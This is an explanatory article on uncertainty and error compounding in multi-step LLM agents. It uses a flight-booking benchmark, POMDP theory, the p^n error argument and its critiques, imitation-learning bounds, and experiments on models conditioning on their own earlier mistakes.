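# Why AI Agents Are Harder to Predict than Models That Answer Single Questions

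## What changes when a model acts over many steps

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Until recently, most people used one by asking a question and reading the answer, and researchers studied how far to trust a model by checking whether its answers to single questions were right. An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to decide whether a system counts as an agent, while noting that self-driving cars and chess engines also have loops. The loop also needs a limit, because without one it can keep triggering model calls and tool calls indefinitely, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains.

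The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives information from, such as tools, databases, websites, users, and other agents. A step is one action and the observation that comes back. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last step. Papers often call this a "trajectory".

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of an agent that books flights. The airline in the test has 300 flights between 20 US cities, 500 customers, 2,000 existing reservations, and 13 tools for reading or changing the records. A successful booking might take ten steps. The agent asks for the customer's account number, reads the account, asks for the travel date, searches direct flights, searches one-stop flights, offers two options, asks about bags and payment, looks up the baggage allowance, reads the booking back for confirmation, and books the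 seat and charges the card.

The agent never sees the whole situation, a condition called partial observability. It learns what the database holds only by querying it, and what the customer wants only by asking. In the test, a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot read. The database is deterministic, so the same query to the same records always returns the same result, but the customer's wording varies from run to run even when the script stays the same.

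### Uncertainty about a single answer

Statisticians sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the situation, so more knowledge in the model would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could reduce it. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The uncertainty is aleatoric because the answer depends on which country the asker had in mind, and training can't supply that information. If the question were about a film that the training data never mentioned, the uncertainty would be epistemic.

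The usual measure is entropy, the average surprise of a probability distribution in bits. A fair coin has one bit and a certainty has none. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, and $\theta$ one version of the model out of all those that the training data leave plausible. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x).$$

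The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average of each version's own uncertainty. The second term, the mutual information, is the epistemic part and measures how much the versions' predictions differ.

Suppose a customer asks, "Does my ticket include a checked bag?" Two versions of the model are equally plausible, one certain the answer is yes and the other certain it is no. Their average prediction is fifty-fifty, so the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic, and reading the fare rules removes it. Suppose instead that every version predicts fifty-fifty, because half the airline's fares include a bag and the customer has not named a fare. The total is again one bit, but all of it is aleatoric, and the fare rules don't help until the agent asks which ticket the customer holds. A single confidence score would be the same in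 both cases. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the distinction matters in practice because an agent should respond to ambiguity by asking a question, and to ignorance by looking up the answer or handing the matter to someone else.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. For the two confident versions, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement, but close to zero if defined by the number of versions that remain possible, since only two do. Kirchhof and colleagues describe this conflict and several others. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A deployed language model is a single version, so its disagreement term is always zero, and the formula counts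 all its uncertainty as aleatoric even when the model lacks the relevant fact.

Interaction again blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The agent can resolve its uncertainty about the fare by asking, but no knowledge inside the model could resolve it beforehand. Whether that uncertainty was irreducible depends on whether one considers only the conversation so far or also counts the questions still to come, and Kirchhof and colleagues think both readings are defensible. They take up a suggestion from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the two labels only record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. They conclude that the distinction does not suit interactive agents, but concede that it remains useful in training, for instance in choosing which examples a model should learn from next.

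### A formal model of the whole run

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, first posted in February, gave a general mathematical description of the agent's situation. A run begins with a task specification $E_0$ and the user's opening message $O_0$. At each step $i$,

$$A_i\sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\,\cdot\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}),\qquad E_i=h(E_{i-1},O_{i-1},A_i),\qquad O_i\sim P(\,\cdot\mid A_i,E_i).$$

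The action $A_i$ is a random draw from the model's policy $\pi$, the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next moves with the tool set $\mathcal{T}$. The state $E_i$ consists of the log, which the agent can read in full, and the database, which it sees only through its tools. A fixed rule $h$ updates the state by adding the latest exchange to the log and making any change to the database. The observation $O_i$ is a draw from the environment, such as a customer's reply, a list of flights or an error message.

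The probability of a whole run is the probability of its opening times the probability of each action and each observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$U(\text{run})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\Big].$$

Here $U$ can be entropy or, for a single run, the surprise $-\log_2 P$. Suppose the customer writes "I need to fly to Boston", and the agent asks for a date with probability one half and otherwise searches immediately. If it asks, that action contributes 1 bit. The customer is equally likely to name any of four dates, so the reply contributes 2 bits. The agent is then certain to search that date, and the database can return only one result, so these steps add 0 bits. The total is 3 bits, and inspecting the model would not have revealed the 2 that came from the customer.

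A single question is the special case with one step and no observation, so the sum shrinks to $U(O_0)+U(A_1\mid O_0)$, the ambiguity of the question plus the uncertainty of the answer. Oh and colleagues point out that most existing methods estimate only the second term. A model that reasons at length before answering has many action terms but still no observation terms. Lin and colleagues show that adding up an agent's action terms alone does not give the total, because each action depends on a history that already contains what the environment sent back.

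The sum measures uncertainty, not the probability of success. An agent undecided between two equally good flights will do fine despite its high entropy, while one that is certain of the wrong date has low entropy and will fail. Oh and colleagues say that estimates of uncertainty should be lower on average in successful runs, but this does not follow from the formula.

Because $E_i$ includes the database, this model assigns zero surprise to the result of a flight search, even when the agent had no idea what would come back. The opening term has to account for the agent's ignorance of the records. Lin and colleagues write a similar sum that conditions on the interaction history instead, which is closer to what the agent knows at each step. Their sum counts the search result at the step where it arrives.

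A harder problem is that no term can be negative when $U$ is entropy, so every extra exchange adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. Yet the customer's reply about the date, which added 2 bits to the total, also removed 2 bits of uncertainty about which trip to book. Oh and colleagues therefore sketch a prototype variant. It subtracts the information gained when the agent asks or looks something up and the result fits the evidence. Otherwise, it adds uncertainty.

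Estimating the observation terms is difficult because the agent's model predicts the customer's messages poorly. On τ²-bench, a successor to Yao and colleagues' test, Oh and colleagues found that the agent's model gave those messages very different probabilities from the model that had written them. They acknowledge that their description also leaves out misleading tools and surroundings that change at random.

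### Five sources, seen from the booking desk

Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers and identified five sources of uncertainty in an agent's run. Two are the classical sources, and agents add the other three.

The first problem is that requests can be ambiguous. "A cheap flight to New York on the fifth" doesn't specify the airport, the month, or whether "cheap" includes the bag. The agent should ask, but only within limits, because a customer may not know the answer or may give up if asked nine questions. Yao and colleagues rewrote their customers' scripts until each allowed only one correct final state of the database. This makes scoring straightforward, but it removes requests that have no single right answer, so a score on the test is little evidence of how well an agent handles them.

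Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is classically called epistemic. The agent may not know how many free bags a silver member gets in economy, or may have learned a rule that the airline has since changed. It can look up the rule or transfer the customer to a person.

The third source is tools and the environment. A real airline's search may time out, show a seat that someone else has just bought, or contradict a second search. To the agent, this is noise. But the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query or checking elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the classical labels fit this kind of noise poorly. Tools also differ in which mistakes they catch. In Yao and colleagues' airline, a payment method that is not on the customer's account produces an error. But the agent also fills in the number of bags to charge for, and the booking tool does not check that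 number against the airline's allowance, so an agent that relies on error messages will miss a mistake there.

Errors can also accumulate over many steps. If the agent misreads the date at the third step, every later search, price and offer will be based on the wrong date. Even when the error rate at each step is small, the chance of an error somewhere in the run grows with its length. Memory can add to the problem. *Belief Memory* (2026) observes that agents' memory systems tend to store conclusions drawn from noisy evidence as settled fact, so "the customer probably prefers mornings" is later retrieved without the "probably". The suggested responses are to replan or to roll back to a point before the error.

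The fifth source is other agents. Suppose the booking agent asks the airline's agent whether a fare is refundable and receives a confident yes. The booking agent is now relying on an answer that may be wrong, and it can't tell how likely that is. Asking a third agent may not help, because agents built on the same model can agree by making the same error.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these five categories are not all of one type. Ambiguity and missing knowledge are kinds of uncertainty, whereas tools, accumulation and other agents describe where uncertainty enters or how it spreads. An unreliable search tool creates epistemic uncertainty if the agent does not know how unreliable it is, and aleatoric uncertainty if its results vary randomly. They keep the list because the categories call for different remedies, such as repeating a query or undoing four steps, and an agent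 cannot choose between these just by knowing whether its uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

### The dispute over whether agents are a distinct case

Oh and colleagues present agent uncertainty as a separate problem that methods built for single answers do not address. Lin and colleagues agree, for four reasons: errors compound, some uncertainty lies outside the model, feedback on a single step may be late or missing, and a correct estimate of risk does not settle how to respond, since one risky situation may be recoverable and another not. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) argues that safety, too, cannot be judged from a single step. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), written from the perspective of reliability engineering, adds that unplanned behaviour can emerge when several agents share an environment.

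The objection is that another field worked all this out decades ago. Control theory and operations research have a standard model for acting when one cannot see the true state of the world, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the classic account for artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of then observing $o$, and a reward. Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step:

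$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

In this framework, every action changes the world to some degree and reveals something about it, so there is no separate class of information-gathering actions. The best policy takes both effects into account. The question of when an agent should ask and when it should act therefore has a precise answer, one that predates language-model agents.

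The objectors can even point to flight booking. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reviews a decade of work on telephone systems that use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with the caller's goal as the hidden state. One recorded call shows why this was needed. The system asked for the caller's full name, misheard the reply as "Athens in Akron", asked which Athens the caller meant, and began arranging a flight from there until the caller demanded to start over. In a small example with three cities, six possible trips, nine dialogue histories, eighteen things the caller might say and a yes-or-no marker for the first turn make 1,944 states. The system gains 10 points for the right ticket, loses 10 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for each question. The POMDP system outscored one that tracked only its single best guess, and its lead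 grew as speech recognition got worse.

In a still smaller version, the system chooses between Boston and Austin, which are equally likely at first, and it hears the right city 80% of the time. After one "Boston", its belief in Boston is 0.80, and issuing the ticket at once has an expected score of $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$. If it instead keeps asking until it has heard one city two more times than the other, its belief in that city reaches 0.94. That takes about 1.9 further questions on average and raises the expected score to 6.9, so under these rewards the system should ask again.

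Researchers still use the formalism. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) models Yao and colleagues' airline as a POMDP whose hidden state combines the database with the customer's circumstances, and *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026) models language-model agents the same way. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) raise a related objection in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. They conclude that agents and older AI systems share one basic reliability problem, an unpredictable environment. That conclusion follows largely from their premises, because they assume a perfect score before deployment and exclude failing software interfaces and attacks, which leaves little except the environment to go wrong.

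Oh and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both see something new in language-model agents, but they acknowledge the link to POMDPs and locate the difference in what the classical theory assumes. Kaelbling and colleagues start from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", so the agent knows the probabilities $T$ and $O$ even though the state is hidden. A language-model agent has no such probabilities for the customer, the airline's website or the effect of its own messages. It also has no explicit belief about the state, only a log in ordinary language and the model's interpretation of it. Its actions are sentences and tool calls, with no fixed list to choose from. The classical theory also assumes that the agent computes its belief correctly, whereas a language-model agent may reason badly from good evidence.

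Size alone is not enough to support this argument. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviewed dialogue systems that were already too complex to solve exactly. Williams puts the possible system actions in practical systems at 10 billion or more, and reports that a few hundred recorded dialogues were generally enough to estimate the probabilities. This was possible because a designer had written a frame beforehand, specifying that a goal consists of, say, an origin, a destination and a date. Nobody writes such a frame for an agent that may open any web page. The booking agent falls in between. With 13 tools and a tidy database, a designer could very nearly write a frame for it, so the example supports the objectors' case more than most of what agents now do.

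Recent experiments have given language-model agents explicit beliefs about what they can't observe directly. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, added a module that performs the Bayesian update outside the language model and passes it only the resulting probabilities. On a textbook partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and a simulated network attack, the module increased the agent's returns and made its beliefs better calibrated and its decisions more consistent. However, someone has to supply the POMDP model that the module uses. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, also found that access to beliefs improved performance under partial observability, but left how an agent could learn accurate beliefs to future work. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains the model to maintain its beliefs as a list of written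 claims, each with a stated degree of confidence, instead of as probabilities over a table of states. These beliefs can cover things that no designer listed, but nothing guarantees that they obey Bayes' rule.

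## How small error rates multiply across steps

Suppose the booking agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next, and a single wrong step ruins the run. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(n)=p^n.$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the ten-step booking succeeds 90% of the time. A 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

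The same rule gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^n=s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. For a small error rate $e=1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate per step, overall success falls to 50% after about $0.69/e$ steps, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can handle tasks ten times as long. If overall success must stay above 90%, an agent with a 99% success rate per step can take only about ten steps. An airline that wanted 99% of its ten-step bookings to be right would need an agent that succeeds at each step about 99.9% of the time.

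When steps have different success rates, multiplying those rates usually gives a result close to what the average rate would give. Nine perfect steps and one at 90% succeed together 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for ten steps at 99%. It matters much more whether one step's outcome affects the next, and whether the agent can repair its errors.

### LeCun's argument and the opposite reading

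Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the rule famous as an objection to language models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) applied it to tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one after another. Correct answers form a small part of the tree of all possible token sequences. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving that part for good, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could help. He proposed a design that would first search for a good answer in an abstract form and then turn it into text.

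The rule predicts many more failures when applied to tokens instead of steps, because one step of an agent can contain hundreds of tokens. At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would go wrong by the 69th token, which is often still in the first paragraph. If a model gets half of its 10,000-token answers right, either its error rate is about 0.007% per token or the rule doesn't apply to tokens.

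LeCun has since called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024). The slides he showed at New York University (LeCun, 2025) state this assumption next to the formula but keep the same conclusion. The argument is also narrower than that conclusion suggests. According to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), accumulating errors explain only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not whether it has learned to make one.

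Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide economically important progress, if an agent's value lies in the length of the tasks it can finish. Raising the step success rate from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% point from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.75% doubles the 50% point again, to 277. On a test made of single steps, these gains of half a percentage point and then a quarter would look like stagnation. The effect appears only when steps are already reliable. Raising the step success rate from 60% to 70% moves the 50% point by less than one step.

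The two readings are mathematically compatible, because an agent with any fixed error rate is likely to fail if the task is long enough, and likely to finish a task of any fixed length if its error rate is low enough. The disagreement is over how far $e$ can fall. In posts reproduced on the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun concedes that training can make $e$ smaller but insists that it cannot remove the problem. For someone who needs an agent to make a ten-step booking, a smaller $e$ is most of what matters. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and in their experiments step accuracy did not stay constant.

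Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are not alike. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5 to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and changes of topic, depend on distant context. Grammar and the surrounding text largely settle the rest. With $k$ such key tokens, their formula is

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

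where $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate of the other tokens, approaches zero as context builds up. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others never fail, the answer is right 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on all 1,000 tokens, it would be right 0.004% of the time.

Most of that difference comes from assuming fewer errors, about one per answer instead of the uniform case's ten. If the same ten errors all fell on the 90 key tokens, the answer would be right even less often than in the uniform case. As long as key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues predict gentler curves, which require $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$ or to stop growing. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. For agents,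 whether $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ probably depends on the task. An agent that shows one customer twenty options runs more searches but still makes one payment, while an agent that serves twenty customers makes twenty payments.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over whether its assumptions hold in the systems people run. The argument assumes that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent of one another, and cannot be corrected later.

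### When steps are correlated

The steps of one run share a customer, a database and a log, so their outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Without independence, the steps' success rates don't determine how often the run succeeds, even if those rates are known exactly. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step agent whose success depends on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each step succeeds half the time and so does the run. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never does. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives one quarter in both cases.

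For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact probability that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. Two independent steps at 90% both succeed 81% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 85.5%, and perfect correlation raises it to 90%. Negative correlation can do little harm here, because two steps that each fail 10% of the time can ruin at most 20% of runs between them. Likewise, the ten-step booking at 99% per step must succeed between 90% and 99% of the time, whatever the dependence. The simple rule gives 90.4%, so for short runs of reliable steps it is close to the worst case.

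Errors can be positively correlated because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent's success rate per step is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. The average is 99%, but 53% of 100-step runs succeed, rather than the 37% expected if every step had a 99% success rate, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Errors can also be correlated because one leads to others, as when an agent misreads a date. Five errors in the same run spoil only one booking.

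In longer runs, correlations between pairs of steps no longer settle the matter, but the chain rule of probability does. Let $q_k$ be the probability that step $k$ succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Then $1-q_k$ is the hazard rate, the probability that a run fails at its next step given that it has not failed so far. The product $q_1q_2\cdots q_n$ is exactly the probability of a run without errors, however the steps depend on one another. The mistake lies in multiplying $p_k$ instead, the share of all runs in which step $k$ succeeds, since that includes runs that have already gone wrong. Lin and colleagues derive the gap between the two, which is the last term in

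$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{1-Q}{Q}\,p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

Here $Q=q_1q_2\cdots q_{k-1}$ is the probability that all the earlier steps succeeded, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and a clean record up to that point. The total error of the simple product is at most the sum of the sizes of these gaps. For a given correlation, the gap widens as clean records become rarer. With $p_k$ at 95% and $\rho_k$ at 0.1, the gap is 0.7 percentage points when 90% of runs are still clean, and 3.3 points when only 30% are. A weak correlation that has little effect on a ten-step booking can therefore have a large effect on a long task.

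Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made 512 runs of up to 50 steps in 134 games. After each step, a planner supplied with the simulation calculated the remaining route to the goal, and the step counted as correct if it did not make that route longer. Multiplying the step success rates gave a prediction that 49.0% of runs would still be free of errors at step 20, but 62.2% were. At step 50, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%. If the risk were spread evenly over the 50 steps, the actual figure would correspond to a 2.6% chance of a first error at each step, compared with 3.9% for the prediction.

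Lin and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same game to separate errors that lead to more errors from those caused by a hard game. The correlation was 0.035, against 0.079 when they pooled all the games, which suggests that much of the pooled figure comes from some games being harder than others. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. When a step had to bring the agent closer to the goal, the correlation within games rose to 0.395. For a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.021 under the lenient definition, which is indistinguishable from zero, and about 0.27 under stricter ones. It is fairly clear that the correlation is positive for these two models, but its size is uncertain, and Lin and colleagues did not test a frontier model on the long task.

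They also had a model answer four unrelated questions in a row and found little correlation in success across questions in three of four conditions, which fits the idea that dependence arises when later steps build on earlier ones. In the fourth condition, the product of the model's stated confidences greatly overestimated the chance of getting all four answers right, even though positive correlation should make the product of the true success rates an underestimate. Overconfidence on individual questions contributed about ten times as much to the discrepancy as dependence did. A monitor that multiplies stated confidences can therefore be much too optimistic even when success is positively correlated across steps.

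### When the agent repairs its errors

The harshest assumption behind $p^n$ is that every error is permanent. Let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they ruin the run. Only the rest do lasting damage, so the hazard rate falls from $e$ to $e(1-r)$, and

$$P(n)=\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the rule gives these results:

| Share of errors repaired | Hazard rate per step | Success over 100 steps | 50% point |
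|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95% | 1,386 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Improving the repair rate helps most when the rate is already high. Raising it from 90% to 95%, for example, doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

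A single value of $r$ hides large differences between errors. If the booking agent misreads the date at the third step, the customer can still correct it when the agent reads the booking back at the ninth, before it charges the card at the tenth. The agent will also fix a rejected payment method far more often than a charge for the wrong number of bags, because only the rejected payment triggers an error message. Over a long run, the errors that nobody catches account for most of the hazard rate.

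In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the first reply to LeCun also raised recovery. The commenter pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which the formula does not allow. Another commenter defended LeCun, arguing that if a model's writing differs even slightly from human writing, the difference grows with length, and the model has to continue from text less and less like its training data. On this view, models should cope well with grammatical slips, because the internet is full of slips followed by correct text, but do worse at scientific papers, which seldom show how mistakes were corrected. A third participant answered that a long text only has to make sense, and need not resemble human writing in every respect. By the end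 of the discussion, LeCun's defender no longer believed that language models were doomed.

In a model that allows for recovery, a run is either on course or off course. At each step, it leaves the course with probability $e$, or returns with probability $c$ if it has already left. The probability of being on course then settles at $c/(e+c)$. With $e$ at 1% and $c$ at 20%, that is about 95% at both step 100 and step 10,000, so success stops declining as runs get longer, whereas under $p^n$ it keeps falling. The model overestimates success if even a few errors are permanent, because those will eventually end the run. Miranda suggests comparing the two curves on systems with a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a bad step and let the agent try again. Miranda has not reported any results.

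The ALFWorld runs give some less encouraging evidence about recovery. After the first error, the remaining route to the goal returned to its earlier length in about six runs out of ten for both models. Yet only 10% of the Qwen runs with an error, and 8% of the Llama runs, finished the task. Lin and colleagues conclude that undoing the damage took too many of the 50 steps allowed. That may be only part of the explanation. A hard game is more likely to produce both an error and a failure, and failed runs last longer, which leaves more room for errors. Either way, the fact that about 60% of runs got back on course does not mean that the repair share $r$ is 60%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of success would fall to 50% after 173 steps if $r$ were 60%, but after 77 steps if it were 10%.

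### Earlier results from imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs had studied compounding errors well before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation, much as a language model learns to predict the next token of human text. But the recordings cover only situations the expert encountered. Once the program makes a mistake, it may face a situation it has never seen and make another mistake.

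In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved the classic bound on the expected number of bad steps. Suppose the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations from the recordings. Over $n$ steps, the probability of at least one error is at most $\varepsilon n$. After that error, the program may get every remaining step wrong, up to $n$ of them. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most about $\varepsilon n^2$. With an error rate of 0.1%, this allows up to 10 bad steps on average in a run of 100, and 40 in a run of 200. Ross and Bagnell also gave an example with only three states in which the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the run's length. This is consistent with the exponential rule, because that rule gives the probability of a run with no errors, while the bound limits how many steps go wrong on average.

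*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The program acts for itself while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. These examples go into the training data, so the program learns what to do after its own mistakes. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. Its bound on total error grows in proportion to $\mu n$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with little further error, $\mu$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with the length of the run. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the run, $\mu$ is as large as $n$ and the bound grows quadratically again.

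Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can often avoid quadratic growth without an expert on call. Their result uses the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models, which penalises a program according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. It requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a program that uses the same parameters at every step, and a set of candidate programs $\Pi$ that includes one matching the expert. After $m$ demonstrations, the probability that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run is then at most of the order of

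$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{m}.$$

The length of the run does not appear in this result. If mistakes can affect up to $n$ steps, the expected loss grows linearly with $n$. For a task that either succeeds or fails, such as a booking, it need not grow at all. In terms of the simple rule, the error rate per step falls as the demonstrations get longer, so $p^n$ stays level. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between the model and the expert. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

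The quadratic growth remains if the program uses separate parameters for each step, and it can remain if the expert's choices vary at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Language models don't fit the guarantee's conditions well, because people phrase the same thing in many ways and no model matches them exactly. The guarantee also covers only runs as long as the demonstrations. It therefore shows that learning by imitation doesn't always compound errors, but it doesn't give an error rate for an agent working on a longer task than any it learned from.

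The problem can be worse for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a program's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's recordings, even when the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, that a program cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. A program that does imitate them will destabilise at least one of the systems, and small deviations there will grow at every step. A deviation that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

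The result applies to programs whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve at most a fixed amount of randomness. In simulations of a deliberately difficult system, programs that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than those that chose each action separately. More varied demonstrations can also help. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast this with discrete choices, where error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps because a program can match the expert's choice exactly. The booking agent can do this when it enters a date or selects a flight, but a robot can't exactly match an expert's grip or steering angle.

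## Why the error rate changes during a run

An agent's chance of success can change from step to step, although the rule $p^n$ treats it as constant. By step 50, the agent is working from a much longer log than it had at step 5, and the log may include its own mistakes. The extra length and the mistakes can each make the later step more likely to fail. But the log may also include error messages, which give the agent a chance to repair what went wrong.

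### The running-sum experiment

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how accuracy changes over a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

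All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free record fell below 50% within 15 turns. That implies an average success rate of about 95.5% per turn or less. At a constant 99%, the same drop would have taken 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking only whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still declined on this measure, which does not count old mistakes against later turns.

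To find out why accuracy falls during a run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the model did worse than on turn 1, so the length of the context (the text the model can read) must be partly responsible. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The length had not changed, so the errors themselves must also have done harm. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

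Larger models stayed more accurate as runs got longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This may be because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. If so, greater size would not reduce this effect, because larger models are better at continuing text.

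Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may make it less likely to continue the pattern of earlier answers. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

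Telling models to recheck their work did not solve the problem either. The Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the rechecking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but a running sum is unusually well suited to this method because the model needs only the last total. A booking agent that could no longer see its third step would lose the travel date.

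Sinha and colleagues also counted how many additions a model could do in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, though newer models have since replaced both.

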